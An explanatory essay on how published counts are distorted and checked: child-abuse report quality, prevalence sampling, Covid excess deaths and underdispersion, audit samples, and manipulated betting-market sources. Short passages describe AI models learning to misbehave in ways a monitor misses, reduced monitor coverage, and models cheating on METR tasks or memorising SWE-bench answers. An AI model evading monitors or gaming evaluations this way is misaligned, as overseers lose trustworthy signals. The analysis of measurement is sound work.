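A report helps the police only if they can use it to find the offender or the child. More than 10% of the reports that companies sent in 2025 contained too little information for NCMEC to work out where the offence took place. At 12 companies, including Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies and X.AI, more than half of the reports had this problem. NCMEC identified about 53,000 reports that year as urgent, or one in 400, and its staff had to search through the others to find them.

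There are also far more reports than different images. Companies submitted 29.4 million images in 2025, of which 48% were unique. Pictures of one child appeared more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Each new copy harms the victim again, but a rise in copies does not mean that more children are being abused.

Meta sent nearly 11 million reports in 2025. At a trial in New Mexico, state officials called many of its tips "trash", and its head of child safety policy blamed federal reporting law for the excess (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*). His explanation fits Takáts's model, since a company has more to fear from missing a case than from reporting too many. But the law cannot account for all the poor reports. In a letter to the Senate, Meta (2026) acknowledged that expanding its scanning on Instagram had produced duplicates, and that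 a technical fault had added violent images unrelated to children.

The same letter describes a new category for less urgent conversations. NCMEC was supposed to keep these out of investigators' main queue, but a coding error at NCMEC sent them there anyway. Meta estimates that fixing the error meant investigators received about 45% fewer reports without abuse images. A police unit that measured danger to children by the number of reports it received would have seen a large improvement, even though children were no safer.

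Companies have gained credit for submitting large numbers of reports of online child exploitation. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* quotes a letter in which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) wrote that many companies "regularly tout the number of reports they submit" without disclosing that millions lack basic information. Senator Chuck Grassley then questioned eight companies about the quality of their reports. NCMEC later told him that all eight had improved, according to the committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. The scrutiny probably helped, though some companies had begun making changes before the inquiry.

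### When flags are embarrassing

A company that fears bad publicity has the opposite incentive, because each flag looks like evidence of a problem. American companies must report abuse material that they know about, so a company can report less without hiding anything if it searches less. More than 2,000 companies have registered with NCMEC, but only a little over 300 sent a report in 2025, and five of them sent over three-quarters of the total. Some of the others may have had nothing to report, and some may not have looked. Meta argues that its high numbers reflect better detection, not a worse problem on its apps. Meta benefits from that argument, but the reasoning is sound, and it also means that a competitor's low number doesn't prove that its apps are safe.

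Voluntary counts can miss most cases. In 2012, US government inspectors reported that hospital staff had recorded only 14% of the harm to patients that reviewers found in medical files. Staff often did not realise that an event was reportable, so embarrassment was probably not the main cause of the gap. But in a 1990s study of only eight nursing units, the management researcher Amy Edmondson found that better-run units had higher recorded error rates, apparently because their nurses were more willing to admit mistakes.

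Social media companies get around this difficulty by estimating prevalence from a random sample. Staff review a selection of what users saw, whether or not anyone flagged it, and work out what share broke the rules. Facebook's sampled estimate of hate speech fell from 10 or 11 views in every 10,000 in the third quarter of 2020 to five in the second quarter of 2021. Over the same period, the quarterly number of pieces of hate speech it removed or otherwise acted on rose from 22.1 million to 31.5 million, which on its own might have suggested that hate speech was spreading.

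The first figure counts each removed post once, however many people saw it, while the second depends on how often people see such posts. Facebook can therefore lower the second by showing doubtful posts to fewer people. It also chooses the sample, employs the reviewers and writes the rules. Comparisons with earlier years became less reliable in January 2025, when Meta narrowed its rules on hate speech and stopped scanning automatically for less serious violations.

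Sampling also requires reviewing many conversations when the harm is rare. In the example of a million conversations, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten harmful ones. If reviewers found exactly ten, the 95% confidence interval for the number of harmful conversations in the whole million would be about 480 to 1,840. That range is too wide to detect a modest change, though a company can get a more precise estimate by sampling more heavily from conversations that look risky and then adjusting for the uneven sampling.

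### What AI developers count

AI developers publish several kinds of count. Anthropic has released half-yearly figures for the accounts it bans and the appeals it receives and upholds. OpenAI describes selected groups of accounts it has shut down, and both companies report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Developers also monitor their own AI agents and sometimes disclose incidents in which an agent went beyond its instructions.

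Amazon's account of its training data is more useful than most such counts because it gives the share of flags that proved false, though not the number of illegal files the software missed. Amazon says it improved its detection in 2026 to reduce false matches, so its next count will probably be much lower even if the web contains just as much abuse material.

The table shows what readers would need to know to interpret the main types of count.

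| Published count | What can change it apart from misuse | What readers would need |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | More users, or one person opening many accounts | The number of accounts checked and the share of bans that were mistaken |
| Monitor alerts | A different cutoff, or fewer sessions under watch | The share of sessions monitored, and alerts from the old and new settings on the same sessions |
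| Incidents | A new definition, or a search of old records | The definition, and the date on which each incident happened as well as the date of its discovery |

Coverage, the share of activity that a monitor checks, can matter as much as the monitor's accuracy. Suppose a developer's agents set off 400 alerts a month, half of them in internal research, where the agents have more freedom. If the developer stops monitoring that research, alerts fall to 200 even though the agents behave as before. The developer could have a good reason for this, such as protecting confidential work, but outsiders would misread the trend unless the developer disclosed the change.

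The number of successful appeals is a poor measure of mistaken bans. A spammer may not appeal, but an innocent user who can open another account may not either. To find out how many bans were wrong, the developer would have to review a random sample of all bans, including those nobody appealed. It would also have to review accounts it did not ban to find out what it had missed.

In October 2025, OpenAI published something closer to a prevalence estimate. It estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people, had conversations that explicitly indicated possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI cautioned that small differences in measurement can greatly change figures for such rare conversations. For example, if its method wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the other users, about two-thirds of the people in the estimate would be false positives.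 The estimate is still more informative than a count of flags because it gives a share of all weekly users.

A developer may keep its incident count low by not looking for incidents that would embarrass it, but California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026 and can fine those that do not. The state plans to publish anonymous totals, which should make reporting less embarrassing but will prevent readers from comparing companies. The law's definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk, so a total of zero would be weak evidence about less serious misbehaviour.

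Training can also lower the number of flags without improving how a model behaves. If training penalises a model whenever a monitor flags it, the model may learn to behave badly in ways the monitor does not recognise. The monitor's sensitivity then falls, and any correction based on its earlier sensitivity will be wrong. In the example of a million conversations, if the old monitor's sensitivity dropped from 80% to 20% and the developer kept correcting with the 80% figure, the estimate would be about a quarter of the true number.

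## How to check a count and forecast from it

Outsiders can seldom repeat the count behind a published figure, but they can often tell whether someone has probably distorted it. The table lists five ways to check. Any of them can raise a false alarm, so the last column gives innocent explanations to rule out.

| Check | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the count with an independent series, one that the organisation being measured does not control | The two move apart | The series cover different events, or a definition changed |
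| Divide the count by a related figure | The ratio moves, or is far from the ratio elsewhere | Circumstances really differ |
| Look for bunching at a cutoff | Too many results fall just on the good side of a mark, and too few just on the other | People worked harder to reach the mark |
| Look for implausible regularity | The count varies less than chance alone would make it | Staff smoothed the figures or reached the limit of what they could process |
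| Re-examine an audit sample | The auditors disagree with the records | Honest mistakes and unclear cases |

Official counts of Covid-19 deaths are a good example for the first four. Many governments had reasons to want low figures, and most published a count every day.

### Covid deaths and excess deaths

A government could keep Covid deaths out of its count by testing few people, defining a Covid death narrowly or misreporting the cause. It is much harder to hide that somebody has died. Statisticians therefore estimate excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above what they would have expected without the pandemic.

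Karlinsky and Kobak (2021), in *Tracking excess mortality across countries during the COVID-19 pandemic*, collected figures for deaths from all causes in 103 countries and territories. They used the years 2015 to 2019 to predict normal deaths, allowing for the season and any trend, and then calculated

undercount ratio = excess deaths / reported Covid deaths

The table shows some of their results, which they rounded.

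| Country | Data until | Reported Covid deaths | Excess deaths | Undercount ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | June 2021 | 25,000 | 16,000 | 0.6 |
| United States | June 2021 | 590,000 | 640,000 | 1.1 |
| Mexico | May 2021 | 220,000 | 470,000 | 2.1 |
| Russia | April 2021 | 110,000 | 500,000 | 4.5 |
| Nicaragua | August 2020 | 140 | 7,000 | 51 |
| Tajikistan | December 2020 | 90 | 9,000 | 100 |

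Belgium was known for reporting Covid deaths accurately. Its reported Covid deaths exceeded its excess deaths by 9,000 because lockdowns had suppressed influenza, so fewer people than usual died of other causes. The same effect could hide an undercount elsewhere. A country with a ratio of excess deaths to reported Covid deaths of 1.0 may have missed some Covid deaths while avoiding as many deaths from influenza. Other events raise the ratio, such as the heat wave that killed people in Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands in August 2020. Karlinsky and Kobak also had to subtract 4,000 war deaths each from the figures for Armenia and Azerbaijan.

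The expected number of deaths is an estimate. Germany's excess was 39,000 with a standard error of 17,000, so the true figure could plausibly have been under 10,000 or over 70,000. For Japan, *Blessing or Curse of Democracy?* (2021) notes that one estimate of Covid deaths was up to five times as high as other researchers' estimates of excess deaths. Russia's excess of 500,000 is too large for this uncertainty to matter much, but a ratio of 1.3 would be weak evidence.

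Even a very high ratio does not show why deaths are missing from the count. Peru's ratio fell from 2.7 to 1.0 in early June 2021, when the government adopted a broader definition of a Covid death and revised its past figures. This is good evidence that most of Peru's excess deaths were from Covid, and that a narrow definition can leave out more than half of them.

A count that misses most deaths may still show the trend if it records a steady share of them. South Africa's ratio was also 2.7, but its weekly reported deaths and weekly excess deaths rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.93. The share recorded may change, however. The World Health Organization (2026) estimates 22.1 million excess deaths worldwide from 2020 to 2023, compared with 7.0 million reported Covid deaths, and finds that the ratio between the two rose sharply over time. Some of the difference comes from deaths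 that occurred because the pandemic disrupted medical care.

Statistics offices and health ministries usually belong to the same government, so this comparison is less independent than Washington's check of police figures against hospital records. It still works because registering deaths is routine and serves many other purposes, and the people who do it rarely have to answer for the Covid figures.

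### Ratios and round numbers

Where nobody has published deaths from all causes, an outsider can compare a reported figure with those of similar places. *Reliability of COVID-19 data and government policies* (2022) points out that Pakistan reported Covid deaths equal to 0.014% of its population, while Brazil, with roughly as many people, reported about 0.3%. Covid kills old people far more often than young ones, and Pakistan's population is younger, so its true death rate was probably lower. But age is unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference.

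Following one country's ratio over time avoids many of the differences between countries, but a change in the ratio still needs an explanation. Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had undercount ratios of about 1.5 in the first wave of the pandemic and about 1.0 in the second. Karlinsky and Kobak attribute the change partly to better reporting and partly to the lack of influenza that winter.

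Bunching usually appears at an official threshold, such as the 65 that New York pupils needed to pass a Regents exam. Counts can also bunch near round numbers. Roukema's *Anti-clustering in the national SARS-CoV-2 daily infection counts* (2020) found that several countries' daily case counts had stayed unusually steady near round numbers, including 10,000 in India, 1,000 in Belarus and 300 in Albania and Poland. Roukema leaves open whether these were coincidences. There are many countries and many round numbers, so a few will match by chance.

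Honest effort can cause bunching too. Runners who want to finish a marathon in under four hours speed up near the end, so a cluster of times at 3:59 does not mean that the timekeepers cheated. The best way to tell cheating from effort is to change who does the measuring. New York's bunching disappeared when teachers from other schools marked the exams, but the cluster of marathon times would remain with a new timekeeper.

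### Figures that vary too little

If deaths occur independently, the daily number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. If a country averages 100 deaths a day, the standard deviation should be √100, or 10, and the number should lie between 90 and 110 on about two-thirds of days. The chance that it lies between 97 and 103 is about 27% on any one day and about one in 400,000 for ten days in a row.

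Covid deaths are not fully independent, because one infected guest at a wedding may cause several. Outbreaks, weekends and rising waves of infection make the daily number vary more than the Poisson distribution predicts. The predicted variation is therefore a useful minimum, and a count that varies less is called underdispersed.

In the first week of September 2021, Russia reported daily deaths of 792, 795, 790, 798, 799, 796 and 793. The mean is 794.7, so the variance should have been at least about 795, but it was 10.6. In *Underdispersion*, Kobak (2022) drew a million simulated weeks from a Poisson distribution with the same mean, and only seven varied less than the Russian figures. In the same week, the United States reported between 1,185 and 2,010 deaths a day, with a variance of more than 130,000.

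Kobak then tested 237 countries and territories over 100 weeks. With so many tests, some weeks would look suspicious by chance, so he listed a country only if it failed in at least 15 weeks or in four consecutive ones. Purely random figures have a 0.07% chance of doing so, which means fewer than one country should have been listed by accident. Seventeen were listed for their death counts and three more for their case counts. Within Russia, 82 of 85 regions failed, while none of the 60 American health jurisdictions did. Using a similar test of weekly totals, he also identified Nicaragua, which had reported exactly one death every week since the beginning of 2021.

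Figures like these can have innocent causes. A country whose laboratories can confirm only 5,000 cases a day may report about 5,000 every day. Kobak thinks this is unlikely to explain most of his results, because the suspicious figures were mostly deaths, which were far fewer than cases, and many of the countries had reported higher numbers before. A country could also fail the test without hiding any deaths if officials spread a backlog evenly over several days or published a weekly average as a daily figure.

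Kobak considers deliberate tampering the most likely explanation for underdispersed figures, though he doesn't think it is always done with bad intent. The case for tampering is stronger when a country has both underdispersed figures and a high undercount ratio. Of the ten countries with the highest undercount ratios in the data he used, the top eight also had underdispersed figures. But Mongolia's figures were underdispersed even though its excess deaths were lower than its reported Covid deaths, so someone may have smoothed them without lowering the total.

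Passing the test is little evidence that a count is accurate. If a ministry tossed a coin for each death and reported only those that came up heads, its count would be about half the true number but would still follow a Poisson distribution, so it would pass. The test also works poorly on small counts. Ethiopia never reported more than 49 deaths in a day, and *Reliability of COVID-19 data and government policies* concludes that such small counts make anomalies difficult to identify.

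The swings in a count mean little unless they are compared with its size. *Authoritarian Governments Appear to Manipulate COVID Data* (2020) found that deaths per million fluctuated less from day to day under authoritarian governments. Those governments also reported fewer deaths, and low numbers naturally have smaller swings. Kobak's test allows for this by comparing the variance with the mean. A sudden jump is often harmless. According to *The COVID-19 Pandemic, Community Mobility and the Effectiveness of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions* (2020), New York State once reported all of its earlier probable Covid deaths on a single day.

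### Correcting a count with an audit

The first four checks can raise suspicion, but an audit sample can also supply a correction. Suppose a police force recorded 1,000 robberies last year and 800 this year. Each year, auditors take a random sample of robberies reported by the public and look for them in the crime records. They find 90% of last year's and 80% of this year's. If there are no false entries, the number of robberies that people reported is the count divided by the recording rate:

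last year: 1,000 / 0.9 = 1,111

this year: 800 / 0.8 = 1,000

Reported robberies fell by 10%, not the 20% in the published figures.

The auditors checked only a sample, so the recording rates are uncertain. For a rate r and a sample of n cases, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n)

With 400 cases, the 95% margin of error is 3.9 percentage points for a rate of 80% and 2.9 points for a rate of 90%. The uncertainty in both years affects the estimated change. The table shows the result for different sample sizes, assuming the auditors find the same 90% and 80% each time.

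| Cases audited each year | Margin of error for this year's 80% | Likely range of the real change |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 points | From a 20% fall to a 1% rise |
| 400 | 4 points | From a 15% fall to a 5% fall |
| 1,600 | 2 points | From a 13% fall to a 7% fall |

If auditors check 400 cases a year, the force can say that robberies fell and that the published figures exaggerated the fall, but not whether the fall was closer to 5% or to 15%. With 100 cases, it cannot rule out that robberies stayed the same. The auditors have to check four times as many cases to halve the margin of error.

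The auditors must draw this sample from emergency calls and complaints, not from the crime records. To find false entries, they need a second sample from the records. If 5% of this year's 800 entries prove false, only 760 are real, and the estimate drops from 1,000 to 950. Neither sample includes robberies that victims never reported. Staff who know in advance which files the auditors will read can also correct only those files.

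### Two different forecasts

A forecaster who expects people to manipulate a count has to decide whether to predict the count or what it is supposed to measure. A newspaper that wants to know how many crimes the police will report next year needs a forecast of the count, while a city deciding how many detectives to hire needs a forecast of how many crimes will actually occur.

Suppose that real robberies will fall by 5% next year, to 950, in the area where the police recorded 800 of 1,000. If the police keep recording 80% of robberies, next year's count will be 760. Now the mayor promises to bring the count below 700, and the forecaster thinks the police will respond by recording only 73%, which gives a count of about 694. Her best forecast is then a 13% fall in the count and a 5% fall in real robberies. She needs to estimate the manipulation so that she can include it in the first forecast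 and exclude it from the second.

If she had made her forecast before the mayor's promise, she would have predicted 760 and given the count little chance of falling below 700. She would have been right about the number of robberies but wrong about the recorded count. Anyone who forecasts a prominent count several years ahead should therefore allow for the chance that someone will make it a target. Once 700 is the target, counts just below it become more likely and counts just above it less likely, so a forecaster who uses past variation alone will underestimate the chance that the police meet the target.

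A count can also jump when somebody corrects it. A forecaster who extended the trend in Peru's official death toll by a month in May 2021 would have been wrong by a factor of nearly three, because the definition changed during that month. A forecast of excess deaths would have needed no change. Similarly, if auditors raise the robbery recording rate from 80% to 95%, the count rises by 19% even if the number of robberies stays the same. Suppose a forecaster expects 1,000 robberies next year and a 30% chance of such an audit. The count will then probably be near either 800 or 950. Her average forecast is 845, but the count is unlikely to be near that, so she would do better to publish both figures with their probabilities.

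These errors grow when a forecast depends on the difference between two counts, as American predictions of the crossover point in Vietnam did.

### When bets depend on a figure

People who forecast publicly or bet on the future need resolution rules, which state in advance how to decide what happened. If money is at stake, the people who produce the source named in the rules come under pressure, even though they never asked to be involved.

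Polymarket is a website where people bet on future events. In November 2025, one of its markets asked whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the 15th. Under the market's rules, the town would count as captured if any part of a particular road intersection was red by the deadline on a map published by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a research organisation in Washington. A later loss of control would not change the result. Someone edited the map to show a Russian advance that had not happened.

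Two days later, ISW (2025) confirmed that somebody had made an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" on the night of 15–16 November, and said staff had removed it before work began the next day. The statement did not mention betting. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that users had put $1.3 million into the market, that some stood to gain as much as 33,000%, and that Polymarket paid the winners before the edit was removed. ISW then removed a researcher's name from its website. One unnamed source said ISW had fired him, but ISW has not confirmed this.

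The edit was therefore certainly false, but the motive is inferred from the timing, and even the timing is unclear. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that the advance was on the map by 10:48 UTC on the 15th, which was early morning in Washington and many hours before the night the institute names. The hour matters because an edit made after the 11:59 p.m. deadline should not have counted.

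The motive is much clearer in a case from March 2026. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of the Times of Israel, had reported that an Iranian missile hit central Israel on 10 March. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) describes how bettors threatened to kill him if he did not rewrite the story. Fox News (2026) quotes his account that more than $14 million depended on whether Iran had struck Israel that day. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that at least one person offered him a share of the profits. He left the report unchanged and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats.

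Instrument readings can be tampered with too. On the evening of 15 April 2026, the reading on a thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Polymarket used that thermometer's highest reading of the day to settle bets, and *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, in The Straits Times, reports that one trader made more than $21,000. Gazzetta.gr's *Γαλλία* applies the independent-series check, citing an analytics company's finding that no other station around Paris recorded a similar rise. France's weather service filed a police complaint alleging tampering. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reported that month that nobody had yet confirmed the cause.

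### Writing the resolution rules

Polymarket responded by switching to a thermometer at another airport, where someone could try the same trick. Using the day's average temperature instead of its maximum would have been a better solution. The false reading raised the maximum by about three degrees, but keeping the sensor five degrees too warm for a whole hour would have raised the average by only 0.2 degrees. *Polymarket ajuste la résolution des marchés de crypto-monnaies pour contrer la manipulation* (Carter, 2026) reports that Polymarket has since started settling its bets on seven cryptocurrencies in a similar way, using a price averaged over time.

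A waiting period would have prevented the payout on Myrnohrad. ISW now adds a note to its map when the day's changes are final, so a rule could use only the final version and wait another day for corrections. But if a later correction can change who wins, losing bettors have a reason to demand one, and Fabian's experience shows how far they may go. Requiring two or more sources to agree helps, because bettors would then have to corrupt or frighten several people who do not work together.

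Good resolution rules for a question about a count should also settle the following points before anyone makes a forecast:

- whether the question is about the published figure or the reality, since "Will robberies fall?" could mean either
- which edition of the figure counts, and what happens if the publisher revises it
- what happens if the definition changes, for example whether the old definition still applies or the question is cancelled
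- what happens if the publisher withdraws the figure or says that it is unreliable
- who decides unclear cases, and whether that person has a bet on the result

American law already requires exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", as the law firm Katten (2026) explains. In June 2026 the CFTC, the federal regulator of these markets, proposed new rules in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). According to another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, the CFTC would consider the risk of manipulation and weaknesses in how a contract is settled, among other factors.

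### A forecast about AI

Suppose that in January 2026 someone gave a 30% chance that METR would report a time horizon of at least 24 hours for an OpenAI model by the end of June. In June METR published its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, gave about 11 hours, so the forecast resolves as "no" under that rule. The two alternative rules gave 71 hours and more than 270 hours, so it resolves as "yes" under either of them.

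This makes a large difference to the forecaster's record. The Brier score, a common way to score a forecast, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Her 30% forecast scores 0.09 if the answer is no and 0.49 if it is yes.

The question could have specified that cheating counts as failure. It should also have included a rule for what to do if METR considered its own estimate unreliable, as it did here. The 24-hour threshold was a poor choice because METR has no tasks longer than about a day. With an eight-hour threshold, all three estimates would have given the same answer.

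Even with perfect rules, this would be a forecast of METR's published figure, which depends on how often the next model cheats and how much of the cheating METR catches, as well as on how capable the model is. Forecasts of benchmark scores have the same problem. If OpenAI was right about the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, a forecast that some system would reach 90% was partly a forecast that systems would remember the answers or guess what those tests required. To forecast the ability to repair software, someone could instead ask how many faults a system will fix in private projects, using tasks that nobody has written yet and having programmers who work on those projects judge the repairs.
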